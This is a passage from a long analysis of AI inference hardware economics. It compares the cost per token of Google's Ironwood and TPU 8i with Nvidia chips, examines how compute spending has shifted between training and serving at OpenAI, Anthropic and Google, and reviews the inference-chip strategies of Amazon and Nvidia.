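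Ironwood compares less well with B200 as replies get faster. At 100 tokens per second, it processes about 14 percent fewer tokens than B200, and its cost advantage shrinks from 33 percent to 19 percent. Cost per token rises sharply for all three chips at that speed, fivefold for Ironwood and about fourfold for B200. In one Nvidia setup that SemiAnalysis describes, giving each user ten times the speed cut a chip's total output to one-thirtieth. Google designed TPU 8i for these higher speeds, where Ironwood is weakest.

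Response time includes the wait for the first token, which is longer on Ironwood. At a response time of 20 seconds, Ironwood's cost advantage over B200 is only 8 percent, and at about 30 seconds B200 can be cheaper. Ironwood is cheaper again for slower responses.

Google's engineers and the startup Inferact spent hundreds of hours tuning the private-beta software for the Ironwood test. They could also choose which model to start with, which matters more for a TPU than for a GPU. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid 256 numbers wide. If the lists that attention compares are 128 numbers long, as in Meta's Llama 3 8B, those multiplications can use at most half the grid. If the lists are 64 numbers long, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, they can use at most a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues consider it rational to begin with models that suit the hardware, so other models may do worse on Ironwood at first.

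However, young software usually improves. SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI355X with the same model, and the chip's cost figures changed between February and May 2026 as its throughput rose. At 20 tokens per second per user, throughput rose 3.9-fold on the same hardware. At 40, it rose 19-fold, partly because the old software could barely reach that speed. These gains are larger than most differences between competing chips, so any ranking from a single month is provisional.

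### The hourly costs are estimates

Ibarra and colleagues measured how fast the chips ran, but each cost also depends on SemiAnalysis's model of what a chip-hour costs. The model combines an estimated parts list with surveys of market prices. For companies that own their chips, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — H200 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* gives $1.73 an hour for B200 and $2.26 for B300. The figure for an outside lab that buys Ironwood follows from the test results:

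$$\frac{\$1.73 \times 9{,}364 / 8{,}903}{1.504} \approx \$1.21$$

The 1.504 is Ironwood's 50.4 percent advantage in tokens per dollar over B200. Using the B300 figures instead gives the same answer.

Renting a chip costs even more. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated in *TPUv7* that Anthropic would pay Google about $1.60 per chip-hour, which they considered a favorable price for an important customer.

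| Who pays | Cost per Ironwood chip-hour | Cost per million tokens at 20 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1.03 | $0.031 |
| A lab that buys the chips | $1.21 | $0.036 |
| Anthropic, renting (2025 estimate) | $1.60 | $0.047 |

Google's costs are low largely because it pays Broadcom's profit margin rather than Nvidia's. Broadcom earns a high margin on the chip. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so it charges about four times what its products cost to make, and it earns that margin on the processors, switches and cables around the chip as well. Patel and colleagues calculated that Ironwood cost Google about 44 percent less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, although Ironwood's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth were only about 10 percent lower.

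At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood would match B200's cost per token only at $1.82 an hour, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At 100 tokens per second, it would match B200 at $1.48. A customer renting Ironwood for $1.60 would pay more per token at that speed than a company that owns B200s, though renting a B200 also costs more than owning one.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of hourly cost fell by about a fifth between 2025 and 2026. Its 2025 percentages imply roughly $1.28 an hour for Ironwood and $2.29 for GB200, while its 2026 figures are $1.03 and $1.86. The drop lowered the estimated cost of every token but left the comparison between the two almost unchanged. Either the hardware became cheaper or SemiAnalysis revised its assumptions.

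### Where Nvidia is cheaper

The test left out the techniques in which Nvidia is strongest. Ibarra and colleagues compared the chips at 8 bits, the smallest format Ironwood handles natively, because 4-bit versions of a model lose some quality. But they say Nvidia leads when its chips use 4 bits. SemiAnalysis has found that the most prominent large services combine 4-bit arithmetic with disaggregated serving and experts spread over many chips. An 8-bit test with aggregated serving compares the hardware cleanly, but it doesn't reflect how the largest operators run their services.

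In November, SemiAnalysis's dashboard, which lists no TPUs, put B200 at $0.044 per million tokens using 4-bit arithmetic. That is about a quarter of Ironwood's $0.181 for the same model, request lengths and speed of 100 tokens per second per user. The B200 result was 38 percent cheaper than in mid-September, so it must have been about $0.071 then, already less than half of Ironwood's cost. The dashboard's results use speculative decoding where it is available, so 4-bit arithmetic may not account for the whole gap.

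Nvidia also did better in a test of cheap, high-volume serving. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source inference program, reported 25,000 tokens per second per chip on GB200, again with Qwen3.5 and the same request lengths. Engineers from Nvidia did much of the work. They used 4-bit arithmetic and disaggregated serving, with 8 chips for decode and between 8 and 16 for prefill. At SemiAnalysis's $1.86 an hour for GB200, that comes to

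$$\frac{\$1.86}{25{,}000 \times 3{,}600} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx \$0.021$$

This is a third less than Google's own cost on Ironwood, even though it includes Nvidia's profit. But users probably waited longer. If the record came from the largest setup, with 24 chips and 5,120 requests in progress, each user received about 13 tokens per second on average, including the wait for the first token.

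Disaggregated serving also allows input and output costs to be calculated separately, because different chips handle them. In that largest setup, 16 chips would process about 533,000 input tokens per second at 1.6 cents per million, while 8 chips would generate 67,000 output tokens per second at 6.2 cents per million. An output token would therefore cost about four times as much as an input token, compared with six times as much at listed customer prices.

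The engineers tested quality with a set of school mathematics problems, and the model got 88 percent right in every setup, the same as with aggregated serving. This suggests that moving the cache between chips didn't reduce quality, but it doesn't show how much quality the model lost by going from 8 bits to 4.

Ibarra and colleagues also compared Ironwood with Nvidia's GB300 when only the Nvidia chips used disaggregated serving. Ironwood was competitive for the fastest and slowest responses. At speeds in between, GB300 delivered about 30 percent more tokens per dollar, even with Ironwood priced at Google's internal cost. Google already uses disaggregated serving for its own Gemini models, so its cost per token is probably lower than in this test. Outside customers did not yet have a well-tuned version of it in September.

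### What 80 percent better means

Performance per dollar is the inverse of cost per token. If TPU 8i does 1.8 times as much work as Ironwood for each dollar, a token costs

$$\frac{1}{1.8} \approx 0.56$$

of what it did, which is a saving of 44 percent. An 80 percent saving would require five times the performance per dollar. In the launch post, Vahdat wrote that businesses could serve "nearly twice the customer volume at the same cost", which fits the factor of 1.8.

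Vahdat gave the 80 percent figure without conditions. On the same day, Gupta and Mugazambi wrote "up to 80%" and said it applied particularly to large MoE models at low latency. Google Cloud's product page also mentions low-latency inference for large MoE models. The figure is therefore best read as the gain under favorable conditions, and an operator running bulk work that doesn't need low latency may gain much less.

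The conditions make sense given what Google changed. In the earlier example with DeepSeek-V3, TPU 8i's new network and collectives engine saved 0.72 milliseconds per token. At 20 tokens per second for each user, the speed in the cheapest Ironwood test, that makes decode only about 1.5 percent faster. The gain is 8 percent at 100 tokens per second and 56 percent at 500. Google has not published the speed, model or number format it used to measure the 80 percent.

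It is also unclear whether Google means its own costs or rental prices. If it means its own costs, some of the gain may come from using MediaTek, the cheaper design partner, for TPU 8i. For example, if TPU 8i cost 15 percent less per hour than Ironwood, it would need to be only 53 percent faster to deliver 80 percent more performance per dollar. If Google means rental prices, the figure depends partly on what it decides to charge.

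If the claim holds, TPU 8i's serving cost at 100 tokens per second would be about $0.10, compared with Ironwood's $0.181. That would be less than half of B200's cost in the 8-bit test, but about 2.3 times B200's 4-bit cost in November. Speculative decoding and better software could close part of that gap, and disaggregated serving might close more.

### The unified chip Google did not build

Part of the 80 percent would have come with any eighth-generation chip. A single chip for both training and inference would almost certainly have had 4-bit arithmetic and twice the bandwidth between chips, since TPU 8t and TPU 8i both have them. It would also have benefited from any progress in manufacturing, and it could have had faster memory.

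Smaller number formats and faster memory could explain the whole 80 percent gain in performance per dollar. TPU 8i reads its HBM 17 percent faster than Ironwood. If Google compared 4-bit weights on TPU 8i with 8-bit weights on Ironwood, the new chip also had half as many bytes to read. Where reading weights is the bottleneck, decode would run 2.3 times as fast. TPU 8i could then cost 30 percent more per hour and still be 80 percent better per dollar, even without any gain from its network, collectives engine or extra SRAM. The 2.3-fold speedup is an upper limit, because a server also has to read KV caches and wait for messages.

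What specialization contributed depends on how good the unified chip would have been. The table takes Google's 80 percent as given.

| Unified chip's gain over Ironwood in performance per dollar | TPU 8i's further gain from specialization | Saving per token from specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 40% | 29% | 22% |
| 60% | 13% | 11% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier calculation of how many chips Google had to build assumed a 10 percent saving, which corresponds to a unified chip 62 percent better than Ironwood. A gain of that size is plausible for one generation with a new number format, but a 40 percent gain is also plausible and would make the second design worth about twice as much.

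Ironwood beat B200 on cost by up to a third in the 8-bit test, which is evidence that a chip built for both training and serving can serve models cheaply. This result is only weak evidence about specialization, because B200 is also built for both jobs and most of Ironwood's advantage came from its price. The better argument for TPU 8i is that Ironwood had lower throughput than B200 when each user wanted 100 tokens per second. A successor built for both jobs might have had the same weakness, particularly if it kept the torus network.

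### No outside test yet

By early December 2026, nobody outside Google had published a measurement of TPU 8i, and Google had published a rental price for Ironwood but not for TPU 8i.

An outside test could take a while. Google made Ironwood generally available in November 2025, but SemiAnalysis published its InferenceX results for the chip only ten months later. Google also hasn't recently entered TPUs in the inference rounds of MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google submitted Trillium for the results published in April 2025 but no TPU for those of September 2025. Google skipped the following round too, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* noted that Ironwood was missing.

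TPU 8i will also face newer competition than B200. NVIDIA says its Rubin generation can process up to ten times as many MoE tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, B200's generation, and that this cuts the cost per token to a tenth. The second figure follows from the first only if a megawatt of Rubin hardware costs no more than a megawatt of Blackwell hardware. Ibarra and colleagues expect TPU 8i to be competitive with Rubin and plan to compare the two companies' chips at 4 bits once they can test TPU 8i.

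Repeating the Ironwood test on TPU 8i would miss much of what is new about the chip. Google's tuned setups for Ironwood run Qwen3.5 on four chips, which the software treats as eight devices. Four TPU 8i chips fit on one board, so a test of that size would hardly use the Boardfly network. A larger model spread over dozens or hundreds of chips would test the network better.

The closest substitute for the missing comparison with a unified chip would be a test that serves the same model on both TPU 8t and the inference chip. The two chips are otherwise so similar that most of the difference in tokens per second would come from the features Google specialized. The difference would probably overstate the gain from specialization, because Google gave TPU 8t less memory than it would have given a chip meant for both jobs.

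## How spending has moved between training and serving, 2024 to 2026

Serving took between a quarter and a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. OpenAI's spending on research and training roughly doubled over the same period, but its spending on serving grew faster. OpenAI is the best-documented case. Google publishes how many tokens it processes and how much it spends on equipment, but neither figure shows what share of its chips serve users, and neither do sales figures for cloud computing and chips.

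### One chip in three sets of accounts

A claim that spending has shifted to inference can refer to a lab's compute budget, what customers pay cloud companies, or what data center owners pay for chips. The same chip can appear in all three, so adding them up would count it three times. Suppose Google installs an Ironwood chip for $25,000 and Anthropic rents it for $1.60 an hour, as SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025. Google records $25,000 of capital spending in the first year. For each year the chip runs nonstop, Google Cloud also records about $14,000 of revenue, and Anthropic records the same amount as a compute cost. Only Anthropic would know whether it had used the chip for training or serving.

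Capital spending also differs from a lab's budget in timing, because it pays for chips and buildings that will last for years, while the budget covers the chips the lab uses now. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but charged $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Capital spending therefore depends on how much work Alphabet expects in later years, and in the meantime the company can move many of the same chips between training and serving.

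### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

Most of the estimates for individual labs come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates companies' computing power from financial filings, press reports and electricity disclosures. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D's share was larger in 2024.

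| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D, including training | $4–5 billion | About $9 billion |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | About $8 billion |
| Serving's share | 26–31% | About half |

None of these numbers comes from published financial accounts. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the last amount spread over several years. In another analysis, Epoch AI put R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 serving figure is derived from that year's total compute budget. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the 2025 budget, implying a 2025 total of about $17 billion.

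OpenAI's spending on serving grew more than fourfold and accounted for somewhat more than half of the added spending. The change looks larger in computing power than in dollars. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its money, its computing power for R&D about tripled and its computing power for serving rose about eightfold.

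For 2026 only the total is known. The table shows how the $50 billion would divide under several assumed shares.

| R&D's share in 2026 (assumed) | R&D | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 33% | $17 billion | $33 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 15% | $7.5 billion | $42.5 billion |

In the second row, serving's share rises from half to two-thirds, but OpenAI still spends nearly twice as much on R&D as in 2025. When a budget triples, R&D spending falls only if its share drops to less than a third of what it was, which here means from about half to below 18 percent. A chip maker that knew only that serving had reached 80 percent might conclude that the market for training chips was shrinking, even though it had grown slightly.

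OpenAI's R&D spending also depends on fundraising, while its serving costs rise with the number of people using its products. Epoch AI estimated that from August to December 2025, OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute and took in $6 billion in revenue. Epoch got the inference figure by dividing a public full-year estimate among the months in proportion to revenue, so it can't be used to tell whether the ratio of inference spending to revenue changed during the year. By this estimate, inference used about two-thirds of revenue. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the roughly $3.75 billion that five months of R&D compute would have cost, even before salaries, so OpenAI needed investors' money for research. If fundraising went well and customer growth slowed, the balance could shift back toward R&D.

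Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown fourfold each year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Information reported in December 2025, according to Epoch AI, that Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion for everything, including staff, which is about what Anthropic now spends on compute in three months. Its revenue has also grown, so spending on serving has probably increased a lot, but the quarterly total doesn't separate serving from research.

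### Work that is neither training nor serving

Epoch AI found that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, used a small fraction of R&D compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The median estimate for MiniMax in 2025, excluding one family of video models, is 12 percent, with a likely range of 6 to 24 percent, and the figure for OpenAI is similar. If OpenAI's share was also 12 percent, about $1.1 billion of the $9 billion it spent on R&D compute went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, failed attempts, data generation and smaller trial runs.

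The size of a final training run can therefore fall while the R&D budget rises. OpenAI's R&D spending nearly doubled in the year GPT-5 came out, even though Epoch estimates that the model was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning makes training and serving costs even harder to separate, because labs pay for it from the training budget but much of the work is decode. Suppose a third of OpenAI's $9 billion training budget went to reinforcement learning, and generating answers took 80 percent of that, as in the earlier example of a 100-minute round. Then $2.4 billion of the training budget paid for generating tokens. Adding the $8 billion for serving brings the share spent on running models to about 61 percent of the compute budget, compared with the roughly 47 percent recorded as serving. The one-third is an assumption, and labs rarely disclose the real figure.

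Google assigns post-training to TPU 8i, so a lab that moved money from pre-training to reinforcement learning would want more TPU 8i chips even if its number of users stayed the same.

Researchers' own use of AI also falls between the categories, because the chips do ordinary serving but the work is part of R&D. Epoch found that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly a new use can grow within the research budget.

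One forecast expects this kind of use to become a large part of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario in which AI increasingly automates AI research, projects how the leading company would use its compute in 2027:

| Use (forecast for 2027) | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% |
| Training runs | About 20% |
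| Serving outside customers | About 20% |
| Running AI researchers | 5–10% |

In this forecast, a smaller share of compute goes to serving customers than at OpenAI in 2025, although the amount is more than 20 times what it was in 2024. Generating data and running AI researchers are also inference, and including them brings inference's share to between 45 and 50 percent, before counting any experiments that generate text. Whether inference's share falls therefore depends on whether it includes only serving customers or all the inference the chips run.

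### Google's tokens and capital spending

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google said it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). That is a 6.7-fold increase, to about 73 billion tokens a minute. Google also reports a narrower figure each quarter, the tokens its models process for customers whose own programs call them directly through an API.

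| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Q4 2025 | Over 10 billion | $27.9 billion |
| Q1 2026 | Over 16 billion | $35.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | About 22 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | $51.4 billion |

The first two token figures are from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, gave the next two in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and the latest is from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). API use more than quadrupled in a year, while capital spending slightly more than doubled. In May 2026, API customers accounted for somewhere between a fifth and a third of Google's tokens. Much of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app.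 By the third quarter, the API alone was processing about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly three times what all of Google processed in May 2025.

These volumes show that serving has grown enormously, but not that it takes up most of Google's chips. At the rates in SemiAnalysis's Ironwood test, 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would keep 130,000 chips busy at the cheapest setting, or 650,000 if each user got 100 tokens per second. Both numbers are small next to the 4.3 million TPUs that The Next Web projects Google's suppliers will ship in 2026. But Google doesn't publish the size of its Gemini models. If they needed ten times as much chip time per token as Qwen3.5, the model in the test, the range would be 1.3 million to 6.5 million chips. From the token count alone, serving could be using a small part of Google's TPUs or nearly all of them.

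The count also treats all tokens alike. If Google includes the history that agents resend with every call, a request can add 100,000 tokens to the total but require new prefill work for only 5,000. As agents account for more traffic, the number of tokens can grow faster than the computation needed to process them.

Capital spending has the opposite problem, because it includes far more than serving. In February, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. By July it had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion, with further growth expected in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). It spent $132 billion in the first nine months, so to meet the plan it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, compared with $31 billion in all of 2022.

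About 60 percent of the 2026 plan, or around $120 billion, is for servers, which do both training and serving. The rest is for data centers and networking equipment. In July, Pichai said that Google had started its most ambitious pre-training run so far, for Gemini 4, and that the company could not supply all the tokens customers wanted. Higher capital spending can be a response to either the training run or the unmet demand.

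Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026, or just over half, would go to Google Cloud, according to a transcript from Alphabet. This split doesn't show how much compute will go to training and how much to serving. A lab that rents TPUs from Google Cloud can use them to train its next model, and the compute Google keeps includes the chips used to answer questions in Search.

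### Cloud customers and chip buyers

Some of Google Cloud's revenue is easier to assign, because companies that pay for Gemini or for products built on it are mostly paying for inference. Revenue from those products was nearly 400 percent higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and nearly 800 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Alphabet doesn't give the amounts in dollars, so the revenue could have started from a small base. But Pichai said in April that these AI products for businesses had become Cloud's main source of growth for the first time. In the following three months, the number of Cloud customers that had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year rose from 330 to nearly 500.

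The rest is harder to divide between training and serving. Cloud revenue rose 63 percent in the first quarter and 82 percent in the second, but it includes ordinary storage and databases as well as rent from AI labs. Cloud's backlog, the work customers have ordered but not yet paid for in full, grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion in mid-2026. A customer that has reserved TPUs for several years may not have decided yet how to use them.

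Chip sales are the broadest measure but the least informative about how the chips are used. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023. Counting chips instead of computing power gives a lower growth rate. Epoch found that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled because the newer ones were faster.

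It would be risky to apply OpenAI's split to all these chips. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 give the five leading American labs the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s:

| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
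| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has only 28 percent of that total. The range for Google DeepMind is especially wide because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips among its own lab, its cloud customers and its other products. The leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch. Other likely users include smaller developers, companies that serve open models, and recommendation systems of the kind that Google's SparseCores handle. A company that only serves open models could use nearly all its compute for inference, so inference may well take up a larger share of the world's chips than of OpenAI's.

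Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. But some of that pays for data center leases and power contracts that will supply computing only in later years.

### Capacity to run agents

In November 2026, Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Total computing power for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with the Inference Performance Index, a new measure of how well each chip serves models. Inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so the average unit of computing power could do about 80 percent more agent work than a year before.

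The 4.6-fold figure is for what the chips could do, whether or not they are running agents. A chip that spends the whole year on pre-training adds to the capacity and does no agent work. Suppose all the chips together could run 100 million agents in the first year and 460 million in the second:

| Share of capacity running agents | Agents in year 1 | Agents in year 2 | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
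| 20%, then 40% | 20 million | 184 million | 9.2-fold |
| 20% in both years | 20 million | 92 million | 4.6-fold |
| 20%, then 10% | 20 million | 46 million | 2.3-fold |

Use grows as fast as capacity only if the share stays the same. Evidence of what people do with the chips has to come from traffic or spending. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of SemiAnalysis wrote in August that agents' work now dominates production inference. They say the rapid growth began in November 2025, when use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose sharply. They also say that at OpenAI, business spending on agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. Together with Google's token counts, these reports make the first row of the table more realistic than the last, though none of these sources measures agents' share of the world's chips.

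Epoch AI warned that on current trends a shortage of compute is likely soon, particularly for agents with long inputs. It expects that the best models would then cost more and that everyday users would move to smaller ones.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) forecasts how many agents future hardware could support. Because HBM limits chip production, Li and Bye used expected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be made. They concluded that the compute produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. Delays in building data centers could postpone this. Whether there would be enough work for so many agents is a separate question.

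### How cheaper tokens can lead to higher spending

Each token has become much cheaper to serve. Alphabet said that it cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 percent over 2025 through better models, greater efficiency and fuller use of its chips. The total cost is the cost per token times the number of tokens, so after a 78 percent cut, spending rises only if use grows more than 1 / 0.22, or about 4.5 times. Google's monthly tokens grew 6.7 times in the year to May 2026:

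$$0.22 \times 6.7 \approx 1.47$$

On these numbers, Google's serving bill would have risen by 47 percent. This estimate is approximate because the two periods overlap by about seven months and Alphabet didn't define its unit, which may be a token or a whole response. If the unit cost had fallen by 85 percent instead, the same growth in tokens would have left the bill almost unchanged.

Axios calls the pattern a classic case of the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile for more purposes. The paradox requires the lower cost to cause the additional use. Some of the growth in AI would have happened anyway, as models became able to do new kinds of work. Many companies would still have bought some tokens for the agents of 2026 at the prices of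 early 2025.

Google's search users pay nothing per token, so they don't notice when the cost of this free product falls. Lower costs affect use through Google's decisions, such as how many searches get an AI answer and how large a model generates it. By April 2026, Google had cut the cost of its main AI responses in Search by more than 30 percent since moving them to Gemini 3. In July, Pichai said the cost of a response in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, was the lowest since AI Mode launched, even though Google had added more advanced features.

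Customers who do pay may not use the saving to lower their bills. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. But buyers often switch to a better model or give the model longer tasks. If a buyer replaces a 1,000-token answer with a 100,000-token agent task, the task costs 22 times as much as the answer did, even after a 78 percent cut in the cost per token.

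During a shortage, efficiency gains may not reduce spending even in the short run. When Google serves one customer with fewer chips, it can use the freed chips for a customer who has been waiting. The same would be true of the saving from TPU 8i. If the chip cuts the cost of a token by 44 percent, as Google's best-case figure implies, spending returns to its old level once token use reaches 1.8 times what it was. Google's API traffic grew by a larger factor between the first and third quarters of 2026.

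## What other chip makers and buyers chose, 2019 to 2026

By December 2026, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had all announced chips mainly for inference or for one stage of it. Of the six, only Google also had a chip mainly for pre-training large language models. The others train on general chips, usually Nvidia's. The industry is therefore moving toward specialized hardware for inference, but nobody has copied Google's pair of chips, and Amazon gave up a pair of its own.

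### Amazon's two lines become one

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began renting out Inferentia, a chip for inference, in 2019. It later added Trainium, a chip for training. In an early account of Trainium, AWS described developers training their models on it and then deploying them on Inferentia.

The newest Inferentia chip, Inferentia2, dates from 2023. Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia*, a guide from a data center services company, says that Amazon has announced no successor and seems to be improving Trainium for both training and inference instead. Limited memory may be one reason. Inferentia2 has 32 gigabytes of HBM, and AWS put at most 12 of the chips in a server, or 384 gigabytes in all, little more than half of what DeepSeek-V3 needs at one byte per weight. Google's TPUv4i also had too little memory. Amazon still found uses for Inferentia, including its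 shopping assistant, Rufus, according to Introl.

Amazon, meanwhile, began using its Trainium chips for inference as well as training. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (2025) says Amazon intended the second generation for Anthropic's training and inference and for Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models. By December 2025, AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips and said they were doing a lot of inference, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025). Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) presented the third generation from the start as a chip for both training and inference, in servers of up to 144 chips.

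Trainium3 also serves models well. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions on it and found that, at every speed, it did more work per dollar than any other chip tested except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The paper credits Amazon's low costs and a design that reaches full memory bandwidth even when it fetches data in small pieces. The chip's main weakness was the wait for the first token. Amazon is therefore the best counterexample to Google's decision, since a product line that began with training now competes with the best inference hardware.

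The example became less clear-cut on December 1, 2026, when Amazon introduced Trainium3SR. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system that uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new chip for decode. The new chip relies on SRAM, so it doesn't have to fetch data from HBM. Amazon's Ergo model generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. At those speeds, an agent's 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about nine seconds instead of 50.

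So far Amazon offers Trainium3SR only in a limited preview, and Trainium3 can still serve models without it. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Trainium3SR as a low-latency decode chip, so it supplements Trainium3 for customers who need fast responses. It is too early to know how much of Amazon's serving will move to it.

Amazon's next main chip, Trainium4, will still train models. According to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a report from the company's December conference, Amazon will link up to 1,152 of the chips for larger training runs and include spare parts so that long runs can continue after a failure. Trainium4 will have ten times Trainium3's computing performance and five times its memory bandwidth, up from targets of six times and four times a year earlier. The ratio of compute to bandwidth will therefore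 double, which suits training and prefill better than decode. This is less of a problem if Amazon has another chip for fast decode, though it hasn't given this as a reason for the design. It expects the first Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027.

### Nvidia's case for one architecture

Nvidia has long sold the same data center GPUs for training and serving. In the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive why the company didn't develop several very different chips at once. Huang replied that Nvidia could afford to, but had simulated the alternatives and found them worse.

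Huang mainly argued that a programmable chip lets researchers change the model. Matrix multiplication is only part of the work, and someone may invent a new form of attention or combine token-by-token writing with diffusion. He put the gain from better transistors at about 25 percent a year and said that much larger gains have to come from new algorithms. As an example, he said that Blackwell was 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper, the generation before it, although its transistors were only about 75 percent better. The comparison shows that much of the gain came from outside the manufacturing process, but not all of that came from algorithms, because Nvidia also changed the number formats, the packaging and the network between the two generations.

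The other part of the case is commercial. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and a developer who writes a program for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, can run it on many of them. Cloud companies can also rent the same GPUs to customers in drug discovery, physics or graphics. Nvidia doesn't know what each buyer will do with a chip, whereas Google runs much of its own AI work and can better predict how its chips will be used.

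Yet Nvidia had already made an exception by the time of the interview. Huang said it had added technology from the startup Groq because some customers would now pay more for faster tokens. Until a couple of years earlier, tokens had been free or cheap, so the best chip was the one that produced the most. When faster tokens sell for more, a chip that produces fewer tokens but delivers them sooner can be worth building. Huang's objection to specialization was therefore partly about the size of the market.

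### Rubin CPX and Groq

Nvidia's first planned specialized inference chip was for prefill. In 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a companion to its Rubin GPU, for release at the end of 2026. The engineer Glenn Lockwood, in *Rubin CPX*, lists 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, in place of HBM, and 20 percent more 4-bit arithmetic than Rubin. The chip would have had less memory bandwidth than Rubin, but prefill rarely needs the extra bandwidth.

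In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the design of Groq's language processing unit (LPU) in a non-exclusive deal, as CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reported. Three months later, Nvidia's roadmap included the Groq 3 LPU but not the Rubin CPX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026).

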